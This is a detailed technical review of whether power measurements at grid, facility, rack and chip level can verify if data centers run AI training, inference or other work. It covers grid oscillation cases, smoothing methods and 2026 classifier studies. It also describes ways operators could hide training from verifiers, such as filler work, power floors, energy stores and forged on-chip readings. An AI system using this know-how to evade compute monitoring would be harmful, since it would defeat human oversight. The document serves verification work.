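Some companies run prefill and decode on separate servers because the two stages need different resources. A busy prefill server processes one large group of prompts after another. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, so processing 16,000 prompt tokens with a 70-billion-weight model takes about 2.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Eight chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second finish in 0.7 seconds. If they then spend 0.2 seconds sending the results to a decode server, the prefill server's power use rises and falls about 1.1 times a second, a rate well within the range for large training runs.

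The resemblance should weaken at a facility meter if the prefill servers work independently, because their power swings partly cancel. It would not weaken in this way if a scheduler sent work to all the servers at the same moment.

Bulk offline inference includes testing a new model on a large set of questions. It looks most like training when many chips share each batch and start the next one together. The offline traces from the National Laboratory of the Rockies do not show how common this is, because each job ran on one server and lasted less than 90 seconds.

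Some scientific codes have the same structure. A weather simulation, for example, divides the atmosphere into regions and assigns each to a different chip. After every time step, the chips exchange values at the borders of their regions, so none can get far ahead of its neighbors. If a step takes about a second, the power trace may look much like that of training, but many simulations have much shorter or longer steps.

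Kimpson and colleagues simulated a non-AI loop of this kind, as well as inference with requests arriving in regular waves. Their classifiers labeled nearly all of these traces as training. The researchers made the non-AI loop by smoothing the edges of a simulated training trace, so the result shows that the classifiers respond to the rhythm, but it doesn't show how often real scientific codes have that rhythm. Hardware can also add a rhythm. On a real A100, the researchers found a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied.

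### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in one job. The model generates many attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems. Software scores the attempts, and the chips then update the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model generates the next set of attempts.

If the same chips handle both generation and updates, the power trace should alternate between the two. Generation should look like bulk offline inference, with power falling toward the end as the last long answers finish. The updates should briefly show the rhythm of training. An answer of 10,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second takes 200 seconds to generate, so the cycle would repeat every few minutes, and a five-minute window might contain only one group of updates.

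Many systems avoid these pauses by generating answers on one group of chips while another group trains. A meter on the first group would record something close to ordinary inference, and one on the second would record training. A meter covering both would record a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on how many chips each group needs.

These expectations come from how the method works. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their undisguised training runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of training, all of them ordinary fine-tuning.

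### AI agents

An agent alternates between generating text and using tools, for instance to search files or run a program. While a tool runs, the model does no work for that agent. Luo and colleagues measured this on their two-GPU server by running an agent, based on a model with 27 billion weights, on 50 software tasks, one at a time. The table compares the agent's GPU power with that of other work on the same server.

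| Activity | Combined power of the two GPUs |
|---|---|
| Agent waiting for a tool | about 150 W |
| Agent generating text | about 800 W |
| Solving one mathematics problem at a time | about 840 W |
| Serving 1 request per second | 662 W |
| Serving 4 requests per second | 792 W |
| Serving 16 requests per second | 802 W |

The drops in power during tool use are large but irregularly timed. Nearly half of the agent's tool calls were shell commands, which might list a folder in an instant or run a long series of tests. The agent's turns also tended to get longer as a task went on, because the model had more text to process each time.

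The server's total power also drops by a smaller percentage than the GPUs' power. Its other parts drew about 620 watts on average, and the ordinary processors stayed active while tools ran. If those parts kept drawing 620 watts, an 81 percent drop in GPU power would cut the server's total by 46 percent, from about 1,420 to 770 watts.

This agent had the GPUs to itself, which is an inefficient way to run one. A company with thousands of agents would normally combine their requests in shared batches, and other agents would use the chips while one waited for a tool. Wilkins and colleagues did not measure agents, but they expect them to mainly affect the timing of requests, with much less effect on how a server's power responds to those requests. One finished answer can trigger several new requests, so agents may create bursts that reach many servers at once.

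Agents that carry out AI research should produce a more complicated mixture, because they also start training runs. Suppose 100 agents each train a small model on eight chips, and each chip averages 600 watts and swings by 300 watts. If the runs are independent, their combined power swings by about 24 kilowatts, or 5 percent of the total. One synchronized run on the same 800 chips would swing by 240 kilowatts. The small runs would also start and stop at irregular times, adding steps to the power trace that resemble changes in demand for inference.

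The main classification studies of 2026 do not test whether power can distinguish AI agents from ordinary serving. Gargiulo and Kulp sort their traces into training, inference and non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari use the same three categories, as does the dataset for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson and colleagues simulate no agents. Luo and colleagues recorded both an agent and ordinary serving but did not try to classify the traces. Deep drops in GPU power would not be enough to identify an agent, because a lightly used inference server's power also falls toward idle between requests.

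## What have grid operators seen, and does smoothing hide it?

Reports about data centers and the grid often mix repeated swings in demand with the sudden disconnection of many data centers after a grid fault. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a non-profit organization of grid engineers, treats the two problems as separate categories. Only the repeated swings can reveal anything about the workload. They can come from the computing itself, as they do in synchronous training, but some come from backup power equipment instead.

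### Sudden disconnections

When the grid voltage sags, a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps a data center's computers running. If the sag is too deep or lasts too long, the controls may move the building to diesel generators, which removes its demand from the grid all at once. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how a routine transmission fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 led data centers at 25 to 30 substations to drop 1,500 megawatts of demand.

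Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports a larger loss in 2026, when data centers on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and a dozen other eastern states, cut their demand by 3 gigawatts within seconds. Utility Dive, a trade publication, lists four similar drops in Ireland, from 74 megawatts in January 2022 to 387 megawatts in May 2025.

The size and speed of such a drop depend on the building's protection settings, so a training cluster and an inference cluster behind the same UPS would disconnect in the same way. A verifier metering the grid supply can see the reading fall to zero while the chips keep working.

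### What the grid authorities have done

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grid, began work on these loads after the Virginia incident. NERC formed a task force in October 2024, published a review of the incident in July 2025 and issued a Level 2 alert in September 2025 (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). The alert recommended practices for connecting and operating large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers.

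NERC then issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains the alert by citing both sudden load reductions and "significant oscillations" that leave operators little time to respond. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. They had to report on their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for failing to act.

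Some of these actions happen to bear on workload identification. Planners should ask what each data center is used for, such as ordinary computing, AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining, and in what proportions. They should also repeat their safety studies if the owner converts a site to a very different use, such as from mining to AI training. The seven actions don't include checking the owner's answer against power readings, but transmission owners should install or get access to recorders that log continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during a disturbance. NERC leaves the sampling rates to be set for each site. A recorder that continuously logged several readings a second could also capture a training cadence.

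In November 2026, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the US. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) links the proposals to concern about large-load transfers, in which large loads switch to backup power and so suddenly disconnect from the grid.

### Oscillations traced to data centers

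Mishra and colleagues, most of whom work for the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, describe the best-documented power swing from a data center. In July 2025, after a local line went out of service, power on another line began to swing by 10 to 15 megawatts and set off overload alarms. It looked like an instability in the grid. Recordings from phasor measurement units, grid instruments that here reported 60 times a second, showed a sharp peak at 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds, and smaller peaks at multiples of that frequency.

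The operators compared the swings at several substations and traced them to one of the two supplies of a data center rated at 100 megawatts. The same rhythm was present before the outage, but the operators noticed it when the outage forced the data center's power through a single line.

A year of recordings showed that the data center's rhythm changed several times. It was 0.7 hertz in the summer of 2024, and the 0.4-hertz cycle appeared only after the site had operated for nearly a year. The most common frequency was 0.2 hertz. Each pattern lasted at least several days. A site that ran one large training job after another could behave like this, since each job would have its own rhythm. The size of the swings is also plausible, because 17,000 to 25,000 chips that each swing by 600 watts would produce 10 to 15 megawatts. But Mishra and colleagues do not identify the workload, and conclude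 only that the swings came from the data center's normal operation.

The power-management cycle that Kimpson and colleagues found on an A100 is another possible explanation, since its frequency range includes Dominion's 0.40 hertz. It is less likely, because thousands of cards would have to cycle together to change the power on a 230-kilovolt line by megawatts.

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes a slow rhythm unchanged. The Dominion case, whatever its cause, is useful evidence on this point because a 0.4-hertz cycle reached the transmission grid. The case also exposes a possible gap in their method. Their search starts at 0.3 hertz, so it would miss the main peak of a 0.2-hertz cycle. They note that a verifier can extend the search to lower frequencies by using a longer piece of trace for each spectrum.

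Most other recorded oscillations are much faster. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, describes one in Dominion's area that lasted about two hours and another inside a Meta data center. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) presents two from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, without giving a cause.

| Case | Frequency | Size | Cause |
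|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, July 2025 | 0.40 Hz | 10–15 MW | Normal load cycle of one data center, workload unknown |
| Dominion, two-hour event | 14.7–14.8 Hz | Not stated | Input stage of UPS units, confirmed by the owner |
| Meta data center | 49 and 71 Hz | Not stated | Interaction between power supplies and the building's network |
| ERCOT, July 24, 2024 | Not stated | About 40 MW | Not stated |
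| ERCOT, October 25, 2024 | About 23 Hz | About 50 MW | Not stated |

Power equipment can oscillate no matter what the chips are doing. A server's power supply delivers whatever power the chips need, so it draws more current when the voltage falls. If power P stays fixed while voltage V changes, the current I changes at the rate

dI/dV = −P/V²

An ordinary heater draws less current when the voltage falls, which helps disturbances die away. The minus sign means that a power supply draws more current when the voltage falls, which can sustain them. *Sub-Synchronous Control Interaction Risk of Large Data Center Loads* (2026) describes a test in which engineers add a small disturbance to the supply voltage at each frequency from 5 to 1,000 hertz. The data center could sustain an oscillation at any frequency where its resistance is negative.

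None of these cases confirms that AI training caused an oscillation on the grid. Choukse and colleagues say that several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing, but the NERC document they cite dates from 2019, before training runs reached their current size. Their own recording from the racks of a production training job is better evidence than any grid event. More such recordings would help, but attendees at a 2026 webinar held by NASPI, a North American group that works on phasor measurement, said that very few recordings from real facilities are public.

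Grid instruments can record the repeating rise and fall in power use during AI training. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026) finds that phasor measurement units are highly effective for slow oscillations but represent faster ones poorly. Their filters can weaken a fast oscillation so much that the grid looks safer than it is, and NASPI warns that reporting measurements more often does not necessarily fix this.

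### Why the frequency of a swing matters

Generators and transmission lines have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate, much as a playground swing does. Small pushes at the right pace build up a large motion. In the simplest model, with a natural frequency f<sub>n</sub> and a damping ratio ζ, a regular push at frequency f produces a motion larger than a constant push of the same strength would by a factor of

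1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²], where r = f/f<sub>n</sub>

With a damping ratio of 5 percent, the amplification factor is 10 when the load swings at the natural frequency but only about 1.3 when it swings at half that frequency. A modest load swing near the natural frequency can therefore do more harm than a larger one far from it.

Choukse and colleagues give three ranges for these frequencies. Below about 1 hertz, generators in distant regions can swing against one another across long transmission lines. At about 1 to 2.5 hertz, generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants can swing against one another. From about 7 hertz to above 100, the long shafts that join turbines to generators can twist back and forth, and prolonged twisting can crack the metal. The usual training cadences overlap the two lower ranges. Training power also swings at multiples of the cadence, so a 0.4-hertz cycle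 can excite an oscillation at 1.2 hertz.

For 100,000 H100s, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates a total swing of about 67 megawatts, which includes a sine wave with an amplitude of 25 megawatts at the cadence itself. In Ko and Zhu's simulations, data centers caused grid oscillations near 1.2 hertz that grew in proportion to the data centers' share of demand. Choukse and colleagues compare the danger to an event in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused oscillations with swings of about 200 megawatts until operators disconnected the unit. That event caused no serious disruption. Dominion's smaller swings had no noticeable effect even on the nearest power plant, because the surrounding grid spread them over many lines.

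Utilities can still limit these swings as a precaution. They may cap how fast demand rises or falls, how much it varies within a second, and how much of the variation falls in a critical frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 hertz. An honest data center operator may therefore have to smooth out the rhythm that a verifier would look for, so a flat power trace alone is not a sign of concealment.

### Filling the low phases with extra work

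The quickest remedy is software that runs filler work on idle chips. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, which checks each GPU's activity about once a millisecond. It starts a series of matrix multiplications when activity falls and stops them when the training work resumes. Firefly could raise power to the chip's rated maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5 percent. However, it occupied many CPU cores, and if it crashed, it could bring down the training job.

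Meta uses a simpler version. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs, a newer Nvidia model than the H100. Meta's engineers found that their power readings came too slowly to start and stop the filler on time, so they let it run continuously. The filler works only on data already inside the processor and backs off when its own instructions begin to take longer, a sign that training needs the hardware. It can draw about 800 watts per GPU, and it slowed training by less than 3 percent.

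Neither of those percentages includes the wasted electricity. A 700-watt chip that spends 70 percent of each step at full power and the rest at 490 watts averages 637 watts, so keeping it at full power throughout adds 10 percent to its energy use. If the chip drops to 100 watts instead of 490, the increase is 35 percent.

The filler runs on the chip itself, so it changes the power trace at every point of the supply. If detection relies only on the slow rhythm, a sensor on the GPU's own cable has no advantage over a meter on the building. A very fast external probe might still distinguish filler from real work by finer patterns in the trace, but neither Choukse and colleagues nor Ardestani and colleagues test this.

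Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler "completely mitigated" the training pulses across the cluster, but a verifier might still be able to detect them. The filler's 800 watts is well below the 1,020-watt limit at which Meta ran these GPUs, so some variation could remain. Meta's power-capping system records power once a second, and if the engineers judged the filler from similar readings, they could not have tracked a remaining ripple faster than 0.5 hertz. Even a ripple too small to cause problems for the grid could produce a clear peak in the spectrum from a faster meter.

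### Power floors and ramp limits

Nvidia has built power smoothing into the GB200. The cloud company or its customer can set a minimum power for the GPU while it is working and limit how fast its power rises and falls. Another setting, the stop delay, keeps power at the minimum for a while after work ends. The GPU's own power controller applies these settings much faster than separate software could.

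Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor of 90 percent of rated power on their recording of a production job and found that it increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Ninety percent is the highest floor the chip allows, and brief peaks can reach 110 percent, so power can still vary by 20 percent of the rated level. The floor alone therefore could not guarantee that a 100-megawatt job stayed within a utility's limit of 10 megawatts of variation. The feature also wears out, and the GPU has a counter that tracks how much of the feature's lifetime the operator has used.

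A floor weakens the rhythm but doesn't remove it. The effect shows up at every meter because the floor changes the chip's own power draw. In Ko and Zhu's model, power falls by an average of 30 percent in the low phases. A floor at 90 percent would cut that drop to 10 percent and make the peak in the power spectrum about nine times weaker. In a facility where one job dominates, a 10 percent swing is still far larger than the meter noise that Kimpson and colleagues assume, about half a percent of the average reading. The rhythm should be harder to recognize if many other loads share the meter.

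Ramp limits mainly affect power use when work starts and stops. Nvidia says power plants may take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, so a slow rise is much easier for them to follow. With ramp limits, a verifier would record a slope instead of a sharp step. If the stop delay is long enough, a checkpoint pause could appear as a short stretch at the power floor and be hard to distinguish from an ordinary low phase.

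Both methods also distort the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. If a chip draws 90 percent of its rated power while it waits, a meter that counts active chip-hours will count the wait as work. Converting energy to operations also fails, because part of the energy went into filler or simply into heat. The verifier would have to know which smoothing settings were in use, and a dishonest operator could claim that energy used for hidden computing went into filler.

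### Batteries and capacitors

An energy store smooths the load without deliberately wasting power. It charges during the low phase and discharges during the high phase, so the supply upstream delivers something close to the average. If power alternates between two levels that differ by ΔP, with a step of length T and a high phase that fills a share d of it, the store must absorb and return

E = ΔP · d(1 − d) · T

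in each step. For 10,000 chips with a total swing of 3 megawatts, a step of 1.1 seconds and a high phase of 70 percent, this is only about 0.19 kilowatt-hours. A cycle of 22 seconds with the same shape would need 20 times as much.

To turn a sudden 7.6-megawatt stop into an even ten-minute decline, the store would have to absorb about 630 kilowatt-hours, more than 3,000 times the amount for one training step. Choukse and colleagues therefore doubt that a store large enough for such rare events is worth buying. They favor a small store in every rack to handle the regular cycle and chip settings to handle starts and stops. The main drawbacks of the store are its price and the space it takes up, but it can also lower the peak power that the building has to draw.

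Timing is another difficulty, particularly for a large battery that serves a whole site. Suppose the battery copies the swing perfectly but reacts after a delay δ. The fraction of a swing at frequency f that remains is

2 |sin(πfδ)|

At one hertz, a 50-millisecond delay leaves 31 percent of the swing, and a 167-millisecond delay leaves all of it. Longer delays, up to most of a cycle, make the swing larger. A controller that predicts the next step could do better. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls designing such controllers an open challenge.

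Engineers may also remove some frequencies more thoroughly than others. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes combining a battery with a supercapacitor, a device that charges and discharges very quickly. Its controller divides the fluctuations between the two by frequency and acts most strongly near the grid's natural frequencies. On the grid side of such a system, a cadence near one of those frequencies might almost disappear while another remained visible.

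### Where to put the meter

Kimpson and colleagues concede that an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely would erase the signature their detector relies on, and they did not simulate this case. But a store smooths only the power upstream of it. The current between the store and the chips still rises and falls with every step, so a meter there would record the full rhythm.

A meter on the store's own connection would work as well. Apart from losses, the three power flows must balance:

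P<sub>supply</sub> = P<sub>chips</sub> + P<sub>store</sub>

where P<sub>store</sub> is positive while the store charges and negative while it discharges. If the supply is perfectly flat, the store's power is an exact mirror image of the chips' varying power. The better the store hides the rhythm from the grid, the more completely that rhythm appears in the store's own current. With meters on all three, a verifier could also check that the readings add up, which would make it harder to falsify just one of them.

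A verifier could measure a single battery for the whole site at its one connection, but the rack-level stores that Choukse and colleagues prefer are inside the racks, so measuring them would take many sensors and the operator's permission to install them. Dividing a cluster of 10,000 GB200s into groups of 72 would make about 140 groups. The controllers already measure the load, but the operator owns those readings and could alter them.

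The verifier could measure a random sample of racks instead of all of them at once. In synchronous training, power use rises and falls at the same rate in every rack of the job, and if each of a rack's 72 chips swings by 300 watts, the rack swings by about 22 kilowatts. If one rack in ten were training, a random sample of 30 would miss all the training racks only about 4 percent of the time. The operator must not know in advance which racks will be sampled, or it could move the training to others.

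A meter upstream of the store can still measure energy use. The store can shift energy by seconds or minutes, but over a day it has to take in at least as much as it gives back, so the meter's daily total includes everything the chips drew from the grid plus the store's losses. A meter on either side of the store cannot detect a rhythm that filler or a power floor has already removed at the chip.

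## How well do sensors at the chip identify workloads?

A sensor close to the chip records the chip's power draw before batteries and other loads can blur it. Two 2026 studies tested such sensors, and each classified 97 to 98 percent of samples correctly. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings, while Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe on the chip's supply cable. Undisguised training was easy to recognize in the laboratory, but some disguises made training much harder to detect.

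### Earlier work on supercomputers

Administrators of shared supercomputers had a similar problem before AI developers did, because some users run programs without permission. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, mention researchers who mined digital currency on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation. To test whether power use could expose such misuse, Copos and Peisert put one current sensor on the supply of a 36-server rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It took 120 readings a second while they ran test programs that imitate scientific software, about 50 times each.

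The reported precision was up to 97 percent, and recall was 95 percent. Precision is the share of traces labeled as a given program that came from that program. Recall is the share of a program's traces that the classifier labeled correctly. The results varied widely between programs, even when only one program was running on the rack. Three programs with high and distinctive current had perfect scores. The classifier identified only 3 percent of the traces from a program that solves linear equations, and confused that program with another whose current was almost constant. It also labeled so many traces from other programs as a sorting program that this label was right only 17 percent of the time.

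Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the idea on a single IBM server, with meters at the wall socket that took 200 readings a second. Their classifier gave each new stretch of trace the label of the most similar stretch in its stored examples. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

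The average F1 over six programs was 98 percent when each program always ran with the same settings. It was about 85 percent in a second test that used a different version of the programs and varied the number of parallel processes. Scores improved when the researchers treated each number of processes as a separate label, so a program's signature evidently depends on how the user configures it.

Both teams tested their classifiers on new runs of programs that the classifiers already had examples of, and both used ordinary processors rather than GPUs. A verifier has a harder task, since an AI developer may be training a model that no one outside the company has run.

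### How a random forest votes

Copos and Peisert used a random forest, as did both 2026 studies. The method first reduces each window of readings to a list of numbers called features, such as the average power or the strength of the main rhythm. Each decision tree in the forest then sorts the windows with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the chip is using more than 40 gigabytes of memory and, if it is, the next might be whether its power varies by more than 10 percent. The fitting software picks the questions that best separate examples according to their known labels.

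A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its examples. A forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of the examples. At every branch, the software can choose only from a small random set of features, so the trees split the examples differently and make different mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari grew 400 trees on 166 features and allowed about 13, the square root of 166, at each branch.

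A new window passes through every tree, and each tree votes for a label. If 300 of the 400 trees vote for training, the window scores 0.75. (Common software averages the trees' estimated probabilities instead of counting votes, with much the same result.) A regulator worried about secret training could flag every window that scores above 0.3, while a cloud company that doesn't want to bother honest customers might flag only those above 0.9.

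Both 2026 studies describe a two-stage forest classifier that first decides whether a workload is AI, and then whether the AI workload is training or inference. Rahman and Tajdari leave absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed out of the second stage so that the classifier can't memorize the levels of particular models and chips.

A random forest can assign only the labels in the examples it learned from. If those examples include no weather simulations, it will still label a weather simulation as training, inference or other work, depending on which examples the simulation most resembles.

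### Nine readings from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from NVML, Nvidia's software library for monitoring its GPUs. Once a second, they recorded how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data the GPU sent to and received from the rest of the computer. None of these readings contains model weights or training data.

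The dataset has 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center chip. Of these runs, 446 are ordinary training, 421 are disguised training, 352 are inference and 185 are non-AI work. The training runs cover models from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights, and use up to eight GPUs in one server.

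Most of the features are summary statistics. The researchers calculated 13 for each of the nine readings, including the average, the spread, and the highest and lowest values. Another 15 features compare processor use, power and memory with their values between 1 and 20 seconds earlier, which can reveal slow cycles. The rest include the ratio of power to processor use, the share of time the chip was idle, and how quickly memory filled up at the start of the job.

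The forest classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows and 3.06 percent of the others. Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for undisguised work, but the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all of the disguised ones. They report that the forest made no mistakes on new runs when the work was all undisguised.

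The forest got that perfect score on new runs of familiar workloads. The dataset has about nine runs of each workload, so the training examples usually included other runs of the workload being tested. When the researchers left out every run of a workload and then tested the forest on it, accuracy on undisguised work averaged 97.6 percent. This figure better indicates how the forest would handle an unfamiliar program, though even with that average, it could often be wrong about a few workloads.

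They also tested whether a classifier works on a GPU model it has no examples from, by fitting the forest on eight models and testing it on the ninth, for each model in turn. Accuracy was 100 percent for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4 percent for the B200. Variety in the examples seems to be essential, because forests fitted on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 percent on data-center chips, although forests fitted on one data-center chip scored above 90 percent on the others.

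The transfer result is encouraging for verifiers, who could build a classifier on their own chips before they see the operator's. But many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models, so the data used to build the forest probably included most of the test programs, run on other hardware. The result is strong evidence that training looks similar on different Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence that a classifier would recognize new kinds of work.

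The largest gap in the examples is inference for many users at once, which is the main work of many AI data centers. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test it. A real inference service may therefore have a false-alarm rate above or below 3.06 percent. At 3.06 percent, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, or one for every 33 windows of 30 seconds.

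### How much of this comes from power?

Power is one of the nine readings, and Rahman and Tajdari give no accuracy figure for power alone. They argue that it is a valuable feature because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same number of tokens. The extra computation takes more energy, but a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip could draw 600 watts for an hour during either training or inference, and process three times as many tokens during inference.

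Memory use provides evidence that a power meter can't. A model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes for inference, plus working space. Training must also store gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which in a common setup brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes. Memory use isn't conclusive, since inference software often reserves most of the chip's memory in advance, but it helps distinguish workloads whose power use looks the same.

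One of their side experiments suggests that average power alone would be a poor guide to whether a chip is training. They ran 286 kinds of inference and other non-training work on an H100 and calculated each one's operations per byte of memory traffic. For 101 of them (35 percent), this ratio fell within the range for training. The ratio strongly affects a chip's power draw, so the average power of these jobs probably overlaps with that of training too.

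Averages also hide large differences in how power changes over time. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU work on supercomputers, reports that a scientific program called LSMS left an AMD GPU near its idle power of about 170 watts for most of a run, with occasional peaks above the chip's rated power. A Llama inference job had such peaks throughout its run. *Minos* therefore groups jobs by the whole distribution of their power readings instead of by their average or peak.

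However, sampling once a second preserves little of the timing information. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy was 98.15 percent with five-second windows, almost the same as with 30-second windows. A five-second window contains only five values of each reading, too few to show a rhythm. The forest must be getting most of its information from levels, short-term changes and the relations between readings. A classifier using power alone would probably do worse at this sampling rate, because it would lose the other eight readings without gaining finer timing.

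### An external probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured only current, about ten million times a second. Their probe is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable. A changing current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the coil, while a steady current produces no voltage. The cable's own voltage is nearly constant, so changes in current closely follow changes in power. However, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which used the same kind of probe, notes that the probe does not strictly measure power.

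For each of their 17 language models, they made ten five-second recordings of inference on an H200 and ten of each of three forms of fine-tuning, 680 in all. They also made 250 recordings of 25 non-AI activities. They reduced each recording to 30 features, none of which depends on the absolute size of the signal. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, and eight describe how the signal's strength changes over time.

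For a fair test, all recordings of certain models were kept out of the examples the forest learned from and used only for testing. Accuracy over the three classes was 97 percent. A classifier that always answered "training" would have scored 55 percent, the share of recordings that were of training. The macro-averaged F1, which weights each class equally regardless of its size, was 0.955. This is slightly lower than the accuracy, which suggests that the forest made more of its mistakes on the two smaller classes, inference and non-AI work.

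A later attempt to repeat the experiment produced a similar score. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* fitted the same kind of forest to 300 newly recorded traces of the same design and obtained a macro-averaged F1 of 0.933. The new traces also came from an H200 at Amodo Design, the company that hosted the original experiment, so they do not show whether the method works on other hardware.

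The very high sampling rate turned out to be unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced it in steps and refitted the forest each time.

| Readings per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% |
| 1.2 million | 95.8% |
| 153,000 | 94.9% |
| 76,000 | 92.1% |
| 38,000 | 94.6% |

The small rise in the last row is probably due to chance, since a difference of 2.5 percentage points is only about 23 of the 930 recordings. A sensor that takes 38,000 readings a second can record frequencies up to 19 kilohertz, which covers nearly all of the variation in the current.

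The inference recordings are less realistic than the training ones. They consist of repeated forward passes over blocks of text, as in prefill, with no decode. Decode usually takes up most of the time a chatbot needs to produce an answer, and it loads the chip quite differently. In one respect the test was harder, because inference and training used the same model and batch size and differed only in the task. The non-AI activities were also simplified, so the 97 percent figure applies to clean examples of each class, with one job on one chip for the whole five seconds.

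### Why the optimizer update stands out

The chip's current fluctuates strongly during the forward and backward passes, as calculations start and stop in rapid succession. These fluctuations weaken during the optimizer update, which is mostly memory traffic, and this produces the quiet interval in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz also made up a larger share of the signal during the update, at 1.47 percent, than during the forward pass or inference, at about 0.4 percent.

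Inference never changes the weights, so it has no weight update. The backward pass is also unique to training, but like the forward pass, it consists mainly of matrix multiplication. The update is therefore the easiest part of the training step for a current sensor to pick out.

We can roughly estimate how long the update takes from its memory traffic. It reads four numbers per weight and writes back three, which comes to 14 bytes if every weight, gradient and running average takes up two bytes. A model with 14 billion weights would need 196 gigabytes of traffic. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update would take about 40 milliseconds. On-chip readings once a second would usually miss it, while a probe with 38,000 readings a second would take about 1,500 in that time.

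The probe's range begins at 34 hertz, far above the rate at which training steps repeat. If it behaves like a simple filter with its cutoff at that frequency, the fraction of a swing at frequency f that gets through is

1 / √(1 + (34/f)²)

The probe picks up about 3 percent of a swing that occurs once a second and 99 percent of one at 200 hertz. It therefore almost entirely misses the slow swing between high and low power that grid instruments record and that Kimpson and colleagues look for at the facility meter, so success with either method is not evidence that the other works.

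The probe can still indirectly detect how often steps repeat. Each fast fluctuation is much shorter than a step, but the fluctuations get weaker during each update and stronger again afterward. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the signal's strength in two-millisecond frames, and two of their features describe how regularly the changes in strength repeat.

It is unclear how well the update would stand out in a large training run. Large runs commonly divide the optimizer's work among many chips. If 16,000 chips shared the update of a model with 400 billion weights, each would handle 25 million weights, and by the same calculation the update would take less than a tenth of a millisecond. The chips would also pause to exchange gradients, which a single chip doesn't do. That pause might be just as easy to recognize, but a classifier fitted to single-chip recordings would not have been trained on it.

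The length of the window also matters. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. If a large run took six seconds per step, about one in six five-second windows would contain no complete update. A verifier could use longer windows, but the update would then take up a smaller share of each window and have less influence on features that describe the whole window.

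### Cost, bandwidth and trust

The two sensors have very different strengths.

| | On-chip readings | External probe |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Nine quantities, including power | Changes in current |
| Readings per second in the 2026 study | 1 | About 10 million |
| Frequencies it can record | Below 0.5 Hz | 34 Hz to about 5 MHz |
| Raw data per chip per day | About 3 megabytes | About 1.7 terabytes |
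| Extra hardware for the measurement | None | Coil and converter |
| Main problem of trust | Software can forge the readings | The verifier needs secure physical access |

Large training runs usually take 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second, and most of that range falls in the gap between the two. More frequent on-chip readings could fill much of this gap, because the chip updates its readings tens of times a second, according to Gargiulo and Kulp. A verifier could also use a Hall sensor, which detects the magnetic field itself, so it responds to steady currents as well as changing ones.

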